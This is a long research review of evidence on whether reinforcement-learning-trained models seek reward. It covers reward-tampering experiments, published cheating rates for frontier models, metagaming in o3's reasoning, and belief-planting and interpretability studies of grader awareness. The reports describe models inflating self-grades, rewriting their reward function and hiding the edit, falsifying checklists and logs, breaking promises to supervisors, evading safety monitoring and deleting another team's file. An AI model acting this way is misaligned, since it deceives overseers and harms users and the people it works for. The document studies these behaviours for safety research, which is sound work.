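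Some people think the forced choice already provides evidence on this point. In a discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that a schemer would not follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal its misalignment for little gain. The reply was that a model with a long-term goal could reasonably expect to get away with it, since developers rarely do expensive retraining over minor misbehavior. The reply is strong, because the commenter's argument works only if the model expects exposure to have serious consequences.

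The same discussion raised a difficulty that would also affect the test of the grader's power. Seeking reward works so well in training that a model with a long-term goal might do it by habit, without recalling the goal each time. Such a model could then keep trying to please a grader that had no power, at least for a while, and so look like a terminal reward-seeker.

### Turner's published criteria

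Turner has committed to criteria that could refute his prediction about reward optimizers. They require a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication to show that a system trained by reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the finished task over the finished task without more reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
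- This behavior came from standard reinforcement learning, not from an instruction to maximize reward or from fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is about whether such behavior would arise without the influence of text about AI. Its criteria include the first three conditions and one of three further findings. Researchers could replicate the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, show that it persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AIs, or provide a credible analysis that attributes it to reinforcement learning alone.

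The condition about the signal is the hardest to meet. A model could do whatever it believed its grader wanted, in every task, without ever meeting this condition. The condition may also exclude one of Turner's examples of reward optimization, searching for the text that a reward model scores highest, unless this counts as deceiving the reward model. It is similarly unclear whether the condition covers a model that writes "this response deserves a high score" for a language model acting as judge. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* classifies that as task gaming, but it is also an attempt to influence the score.

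Whether a model reaches the 70% threshold depends on the mix of tasks. A model that chose reward 90% of the time in coding and 40% of the time elsewhere would average 65% if half the tasks were coding and 80% if four-fifths were.

What counts as "standard" training is also open to interpretation. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude Opus model on 80 environments it knew were hackable. The training algorithm may have been ordinary, but no developer would choose that mix of tasks for a product.

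The criteria could also be too easy to meet, because they don't explicitly exclude an agent that got reward for tampering during training. Suppose a small network starts from random parameters and learns, over many different tasks, to press a button that raises its reward. It was trained on no text about AI, so it might satisfy both sets of criteria, although the selection reading also predicts that it will learn to press the button. Requiring a kind of tampering that training never rewarded would fix this.

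## Experiments in which agents could alter their reward

Several research groups have given an agent the means to change its own reward and recorded what it learned. In most of these experiments, tampering earned reward during training, so it should spread whether reward is a selection signal or the agent's goal. The experiments can still show how far tampering spreads and whether the agent gets as much reward as a competent reward-seeker would.

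### Language models that graded their own answers

Africa and Ting's proof that a reward maximizer will prefer tampering to honest work compares two plans. Suppose tampering gives a reward of 1 per step, honest work gives at most 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Tampering forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Working honestly for one step and tampering afterwards is worth at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. The agent can't make up the missing 0.8 later, because it already gets the maximum reward at every later step. The argument works for any discount factor below 1, as long as the agent can tamper in every state.

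A model that grades its own work can alter its reward if the grade is the reward, since it can always give itself a 1. To test this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
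|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

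Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the self-grade had no effect on reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and letting the self-grade set the reward added about 0.37. On the other two tasks, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

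Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a certain reward from tampering more attractive. But some of the difference arises because accuracy limits inflation: a model that is right 80% of the time can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20, while one that is right 5% of the time can inflate it by up to 0.95.

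The reward in this condition was only the grade, so a good summary earned no more than a bad one. The accuracy of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that the model abandoned its task for reward. The update also reinforced the tokens of the answer along with those of the grade, whatever the answer was, so the summaries could get worse without any correction. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward, but correct answers added nothing to the reward in this condition. It is more likely that the model kept a skill it already had.

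Selection is enough to explain the inflated grades. High grades earned high rewards, so REINFORCE made them more common. A reward-seeking model would also have inflated its grades. Researchers could test which explanation is right by convincing a trained model that low grades now earn reward, without updating it further. A reward-seeker should start giving itself low grades, while a model with a habit of writing high grades should keep writing them. Africa and Ting did not run this test.

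### A reset button that paid less than the task

Metoyer made tampering less rewarding than the task by capping what the agent could gain from resetting its three needs at 0.75 in total.

The cap holds because the agent loses as much reward when its needs grow as it gains by relieving them later. The first press reduces the drive, the sum of the squared needs, from 0.75 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/40 per step, after four steps each is 0.1 and the drive is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The agent has by then lost 0.03 in small negative rewards, so a second press, which gives 0.03, only makes up the loss. By contrast, solving the puzzle gives a reward close to 1 if the agent is quick.

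In the main game, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Metoyer trained agents with PPO for two million steps in four settings, with 20 random starts each. Agents learned to solve the puzzle in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 runs with it. In a second game with a key and a locked door, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it.

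The agents that failed were not maximizing reward. On 200 sampled layouts, their typical total discounted reward was about 0.69 to 0.72, less than half of what the best solutions earned.

Their policies were also close to random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over its actions, and with seven actions it can't exceed 1.946. Median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with the reset action, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. A random policy would press reset in 14% of steps. These agents pressed it in 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, and less often than chance in two settings. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

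Metoyer calls the result wireheading, but also summarizes it more cautiously as a failure by PPO to learn the task, with a policy that stayed diffuse. Only 7 of 77 runs showed the decline Metoyer had predicted, in which agents first learn to reach the goal and then give it up for the button.

A likely cause is that the button removed the hints that lead the agent toward the goal. Without the button, picking up the key and opening the door give large rewards because they relieve needs. If the button has already brought the needs near zero, picking up the key gives almost no reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents rewarded only for solving the puzzle also lacked these hints, yet they did better than agents with the button. In one setting, 11 of 20 solved it, against 1 of 20 with the button.

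Charging for each press restored the task in that setting.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

In a simplified version of the game, the best policy stops pressing once the cost exceeds about 0.011. Before the run, Metoyer registered a prediction that agents would keep tampering at a cost of 0.1. The results did not support 9 of the 23 hypotheses registered over the project.

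Pursuit of reward does not explain these runs, since a competent reward-seeker would have solved the puzzle at every cost level. Nor do the runs show reward strongly reinforcing a particular habit, because the policies barely moved away from random. An easy source of reward can therefore ruin training without producing an agent that pursues reward. The closest precedent Metoyer cites is an experiment by Burda and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for seeing things it could not predict and gave it a television whose channel it could change. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still found the real goal.

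### Gridworlds with language-model agents

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments for studying unsafe behavior. In some of them, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that records what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine of these environments into text and gave them to language models.

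Tomato Watering is the game that most directly involves tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The reward depends on how the plants look, so using the bucket is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Çağatan and Zhao ran four models without any training on the game, each for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
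|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Three of the four models got more reward than their watering earned. But the prompt contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. It did not explain what earned reward, so a model could have walked to the bucket without knowing what the bucket did. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible observed reward at about 55, based on the original environments. Even if the shorter episodes halve that figure, GPT-5-mini got about half of the most an agent could get by tampering.

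Good scores can be misleading in the same way. In an environment with an off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score because it did not resist being shut down. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

In another environment, Absent Supervisor, the agent should never take a certain shortcut, but it loses reward for taking it only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A reward-seeker that understood the rules would have taken it only when the supervisor was away, so these untrained models were probably just taking the shortest path.

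Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both observed reward and the hidden score, without the gap that appeared later. After training on Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Because the reward favored the shortcut, this gap is expected whether reward is only a selection signal or also the agent's goal.

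In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps around a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, and their observed reward settled at about 22, with a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models found this trick at once and never tried completing a lap. But the reward also gave them little reason to prefer laps, since the untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did complete laps, had an observed reward of only 24 and a hidden score of 48. When two behaviors earn almost the same reward, what the model tries first can determine which one it learns.

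Several changes to training made little difference. Assigning credit to single steps or keeping a longer record of past moves led to the same behavior. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed it. A small bonus for varied output had almost no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on Tomato Watering, so their study is weak evidence about whether training on a flawed reward leads a model to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. It is good evidence that such training widens the gap between the reward and what its designers intended.

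### From flattery to editing the reward function

From the first round of training, Africa and Ting's models could raise their reward by tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the harder question of whether a model that has learned milder tricks will tamper when it first gets the chance. This was probably the first experiment of its kind on a large language model.

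"Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (Denison et al., 2024) trained a language model on a curriculum of environments in which the dishonest way to earn reward became steadily more serious. The model could earn reward first by agreeing with the user's politics, then by flattering a user in a task that involved tools, and then by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The last environment was held out from training. In it, the model worked with a mock copy of its own training code and could rewrite the function that computed its reward.

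The model trained on the full curriculum rewrote the function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of the 45, it also tried to hide the change. Turner's 2025 post gives a lower count, 8 in 33,000, without explaining how he arrived at it, but it is close to the seven cases in which the model tried to hide the change.

The main control was a model trained to be helpful that had not gone through the curriculum. It never tampered in 100,000 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.003%, or about one case in 32,768 trials. Both counts, 45 and 8, are well above that, so the curriculum almost certainly made tampering more likely, whichever count is right.

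Denison and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the tampering. Retraining a model not to game the early environments reduced tampering in the last one but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the curriculum did not prevent it.

Turner counts the experiment as support for the selection reading, because the model could see that its reward function was editable and almost always left it alone. The 0.14% rate of editing is about 500 times lower than the 70% his criteria require of a reward optimizer. On the opposing interpretation, the important result is that the rate was above zero. No update had ever rewarded editing a reward function, yet some models did it after learning to flatter people and falsify a checklist, and more capable models or more training on flawed graders could raise the rate.

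In the new-opportunity design, a reward-seeker that noticed its chance should tamper often, so the low rate is evidence that this training didn't produce one. That evidence isn't very strong, because a model may read the code and still not think of changing it. The 45 cases also don't establish that the model wanted reward. Falsifying a checklist and falsifying a reward function both involve editing a file so that a score looks better, and a habit of doing one could carry over to the other. A second file that displayed a score without affecting reward would have helped to distinguish such a habit from a desire for reward, but the experiment didn't include one. Denison and colleagues also acknowledge that their environments exaggerate the incentives to game, so the rate is weak evidence about models in ordinary use.

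### Later tests of whether cheating spreads

Later experiments have tested the same idea with different methods, though none is a close replication. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model fine-tuned on examples of cheating that did little harm went on to cheat in tasks where doing so meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. The paper cautions that the model's awareness of being tested may have played a role. Misconduct also spread in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models, which began to sabotage safety research after learning to cheat on coding tests.

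Anthropic has since run a much larger experiment, training an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew were hackable. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, tampered with its reward in simulated tests. It also carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation, research sabotage, or attempts to get reward beyond the current episode, and they concluded that the model appears to seek reward within the episode.

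This is stronger evidence for the pursuit reading than Denison and colleagues' 45 cases, because one motive would explain both the presence of several kinds of misconduct and the absence of others. A model that wanted long-term power should have shown some interest in preserving itself. But some of the 80 environments may have rewarded editing a scorer, in which case the tampering could be an extension of a trained habit. The researchers also describe the model as acting "in pursuit of task success", which is not quite the same as pursuing reward. A model trying to pass its task by any means would tamper with a scorer that stood in its way, even if it did not care about the number that the training algorithm uses.

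### How often deployed models cheat

Most of the evidence people cite about reward-seeking in commercial models comes from models cheating on the tasks that testers set them, usually without changing anything that affects their own training.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, made this behavior widely known. METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one research task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks cheating may have been more common on the research tasks partly because the model could see the whole scoring function.

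o3 often knew it was cheating. In one case, METR asked it ten times whether its plan was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. In another task, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt told it that its work would help scientists and have real consequences. The people who did METR's tasks for comparison had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

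Instructing the model not to hack its reward did not reduce reward hacking much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports METR's results for several prompts. The model hacked its reward in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt also asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the increase could easily be chance.

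In June 2026, METR reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. It was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

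In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The institute attributed the cheating largely to developers' particular training methods, not just to how capable a model is. It also warned against inferring a humanlike intention to deceive.

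Some of the newest models cheat far less. On December 1, the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating test of 25 scenarios. The tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists the results for most of the models in the table.

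| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table mainly compares developers, and its rates cannot be compared directly with METR's or the UK institute's, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts as cheating both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a large file that another team was using.

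How often a model cheats in these tests is weak evidence about whether it seeks reward because, as METR points out, the model receives no reward for its score. Cheating is evidence that training rewarded something similar, but that is consistent with reward being either the model's goal or only a selection signal. In some of METR's cases the model changed the scoring code, but that code scored the test and not the model's training. A model that wanted reward might have cheated because it thought it was in training, while a model with a habit of cheating would have done so whatever it thought.

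A flawed reward can also teach a model a habit that is clearly not a motive. MIRI says that OpenAI trained a model with a reward model that gave higher scores to text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The trained model mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used its output to train later models, which became fixated on them too.

A drop in cheating is just as hard to interpret. METR wrote in June that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how METR's tests worked. If developers penalize cheating whenever they catch it, a model with bad habits and a reward-seeker should both cheat less. But the reward-seeker would start cheating again wherever it believed cheating would be rewarded, and an average over 25 scenarios can't be used to distinguish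 it from a model that has stopped.

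## Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded

Researchers cannot identify a reward-seeker from average cheating rates, so they have also studied what models believe about their graders. They have read the reasoning models write before acting, and they have changed models' beliefs to see whether behavior changes.

### What models write about their graders

OpenAI's o3 writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, traces how this reasoning changed during a part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to make the model more capable and came before any safety training.

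Some researchers use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game. A model that wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code is metagaming, whether or not such tests exist.

Metagaming became more common on both alignment tests and OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering work. On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tests, so o3 was not writing this regardless of the task.

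In Log Falsification, a test where the model can fake records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. In another test, where the model learns that a high score on a quiz will block its deployment, o3 increasingly reasoned about being evaluated as training went on. The researchers found no such increase when a low score would block deployment instead.

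The model also searched its files for a grader more often as training went on. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training, so rewards for cheating probably don't explain much of the increase. Thinking about hidden tests may help a model write correct code, or it may have been reinforced only because it appeared alongside correct answers, since the update strengthens everything in a rewarded response.

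OpenAI later gave o3 safety training, which had very different effects on metagaming in different tests.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| The quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In Log Falsification, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to think about oversight without writing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which happened. In the quiz, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

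Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its employees and the coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

### Four readings of "to get higher reward"

In one test, an o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned that it had to choose what to say "to maximize final reward". Turner's 2025 post gives four explanations for such remarks, and each would lead us to expect the model to behave differently in other situations.

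| Explanation | What the model is doing | What we would expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | Using "reward" to mean doing the task well | It does the task even if that earns less reward |
| Imitation | Repeating how its pretraining text describes AIs | It may mention reward without acting on it |
| A means | Seeking reward to get something else, such as avoiding modification | It stops if reward no longer helps with that |
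| An end | Seeking reward for its own sake | It continues even if reward has no further effect |

The remark fits the first explanation quite well, because the checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably and wrote that it wanted to pass.

Loose wording does not explain every case. Højmark and colleagues describe an example in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is.

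In tests designed to elicit this behavior, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. In some cases, then, the models must have acted for the grader without writing about it.

Searching for the word "reward" would also miss some of the reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to mean oversight outside the scenario. They had to read many transcripts by hand to discover this.

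A model can also reason about its grader at length and then ignore what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore distinguish metagaming from reward-seeking and say that neither implies the other. To find out whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, researchers have to change those beliefs.

### Planting opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by changing only those beliefs and seeing how much the model's behavior changes. Each measurement applies to only one kind of task, since a model might try to please users in conversation and graders in coding.

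Capable models often recognize a grader preference stated in the prompt as a test. When GPT-5.5 read that a grader and the users preferred different code styles, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' style. Another model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice, so its answer looked like loyalty to users even though it was seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, a method that Jose and Stastny used to change a model's opinion of cheating. The documents include articles, memos and transcripts from a fictional world in which a claim about what is rewarded is true. In one, a screencast script, solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of code quality checks. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers, but the researchers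 left out examples of AI models acting on it, because a model might simply imitate them.

The claims concerned three choices in Python code: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or letting the program fail. These are matters of taste, so a model has little reason of its own to prefer either option. The documents attributed preferences to four authorities:

- the automated grader that scores code in OpenAI's training
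- people who use AI coding assistants
- OpenAI's leadership
- European Union law, in the form of an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act"

The researchers expected the law to matter least to a coding model and included it as a control.

In early experiments, each model read about only one authority's preference. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the experiments could not identify which one they were trying to please. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

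The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other and swaps their preferences in a second copy of the model.

The measure compares how often the two copies use a feature *f*, such as comprehensions. Let G be the grader and D the other authority, and let R be the share of programs that contain the feature. The gap is

Δ = logit R(G wants *f*, D wants the opposite) − logit R(G wants the opposite, D wants *f*)

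where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), known as the log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the other authority.

The raw difference between the two percentages is easier to read, but it has little room to grow when a model already uses a feature nearly always or nearly never. An increase from 50% to 60% adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, while one from 98% to 99% adds about 0.70 because it roughly halves the number of programs without the feature.

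Because log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, Højmark and colleagues calculate each share as if they had seen one extra program with the feature and one without it.

### The check on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues first built three models with known aims, because nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained one copy to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

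To make each copy, they gave the model a workspace of files in which the three authorities wanted different things, and told it to act for one of them. They kept the runs in which it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning to present acting for that authority as its own goal, without mentioning the instruction. Then they fine-tuned the copy on these rewritten runs.

On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the rates of the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in the grader's favor. The method was also mostly right on three other sets of coding tasks.

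The user-pleasing model was the exception. When its documents described a conflict between users and the grader, the average gap slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and tended to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests. In separate checks, the user-pleasing model had learned its new aim least well of the three. The error also shrank during development as the researchers added more varied training data.

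These explanations are reasonable, and the gap had moved toward users compared with the original model, as it should have. But if the measure can give the wrong sign for a model trained to please users, a single gap from an unfamiliar model is hard to interpret. The change in the gap between two versions of the same model is more trustworthy, since any bias in the documents affects both.

### How the grader's pull grew during o3's training

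Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stage of o3's training. They paired the four authorities in all six possible ways and combined each pair with three style choices and two opposite sets of beliefs, which meant fine-tuning 36 models for each checkpoint. They then tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved a moral choice, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they scored only the style of the code.

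The average gap in the grader's favor rose from the early to the late checkpoints whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so o3 had not just become more responsive to whatever authority it read about.

Better recall could still produce the same pattern. Suppose the early checkpoint already favored the grader but often failed to recall the documents while coding. A later checkpoint with the same preference and better recall would have a larger gap. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other alternatives, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

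The increase was clearest on the short Python tasks and on Broken Promises, a test described below. It was smaller, and for some pairs uncertain or slightly negative, on programming exercises from a public benchmark and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma.

A model that follows the grader's taste in quotation marks does users almost no harm, so the researchers also tested a choice that matters more. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

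In Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without the tool. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
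| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 87 to 13 (about 6.7) with one belief and 9 to 91 (about 0.10) with the other. Changing the belief therefore multiplied the odds by about 68, a gap of about 4.2 in natural log-odds. For the early checkpoint, it multiplied the odds by about 2.1, a gap of 0.75.

The late checkpoint broke its promise more often when the grader wanted the task completed and the leadership did not than when their preferences were swapped. A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often when the leadership wanted the task completed. A model that cared about honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise whatever it believed about the grader.

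The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards task completion. It may already have believed this about the grader, in which case only the documents saying the opposite would have changed its belief. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets discuss honesty and make it more prominent.

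In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any lie as a serious failure. It then considered the grader's likely response and reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it stopped to explain the problem. It planned to make the promise and edit the file anyway, and wrote, "This is explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues also selected this transcript for its clarity, but they found the same contrast between early and late checkpoints on Log Falsification.

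### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research trained two other models to cheat, one starting from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the reward depended only on unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in the training, so these models were a more independent test of the method.

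The table gives the average difference in the use of comprehensions, in the grader's favor, when the grader conflicts with each of the other three authorities in the documents.

| Model | Before Redwood's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

With users as the other authority, the difference rose from 29 to 83 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that its gpt-oss-120b model learned to seek reward faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about reward more explicitly.

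A habit of editing test files would not make a model care whether its grader favors comprehensions, and the documents never mentioned test files. Redwood's training therefore seems to have strengthened a general tendency to do what the grader favors, at least in gpt-oss-120b. This matters for the toy model of how reward-seeking spreads, which depends on reasoning about graders carrying over from one kind of task to another.

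The trained models were compared only with the original models, so it is unclear how much of the change came from rewarding the cheating and how much would have come from the same amount of reinforcement learning with reliable tests. The results for Kimi K2.5 were also less consistent. In Broken Promises, its gaps were small or negative and very uncertain, mainly because it almost never wrote one of the two styles of error handling there.

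### Evidence from inside Claude

Anthropic has checked whether its models think about graders without writing those thoughts down. It published the results in system cards, the long testing reports that accompany its new models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first describes written reasoning from early in training, in which the model speculated about graders in tasks that never mentioned one. In one case, it was adding a post to a business's social media scheduler and listed what "the grader probably checks". In another, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier one.

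Anthropic found such cases concerning because they implied that the model put looking successful ahead of being successful. The company did not see clear examples in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did.

To find reasoning that the model did not write out, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into short English descriptions. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, decoded the activations at 50 random points in each, and had a version of Claude judge whether the descriptions were about a grader.

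In around 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those with prompts that did mention grading, the model seemed to be trying to game the grader. Anthropic does not treat these figures as precise. The true rates could be lower, because the tool can invent descriptions, or higher, because it examined only a small part of each episode.

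Twelve days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, reported a more thorough study. The researchers divided coding environments into two groups by how likely a model was to exploit the AI graders that scored its work. Activations related to graders were more common in the high-risk group, and attempts to game the grader, as judged from the activations, occurred almost exclusively in that group.

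In the high-risk environments, grader awareness grew during training. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes and so missed most of this awareness. Probes, which compare activations with a pattern associated with a concept, gave similar results. Anthropic also tried to find grader awareness with a sparse autoencoder and failed.

The researchers then tested whether these activations affect behavior. They recorded activations for the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and for versions that added that the code would be graded or that the Assistant was exploiting a judge. They used the difference between the two sets as a pattern for grader awareness and suppressed it while the model worked.

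When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the model presented fewer small decisions as judgment calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and declared less often that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward in these environments also fell, most of all when the researchers used the pattern for a style that exploits an AI judge.

So at least in some environments, representing the grader helps the model earn reward. Where the grader has preferences that a model can learn to satisfy, this is evidence against Turner's expectation that models would have little need to develop features about reward during training.

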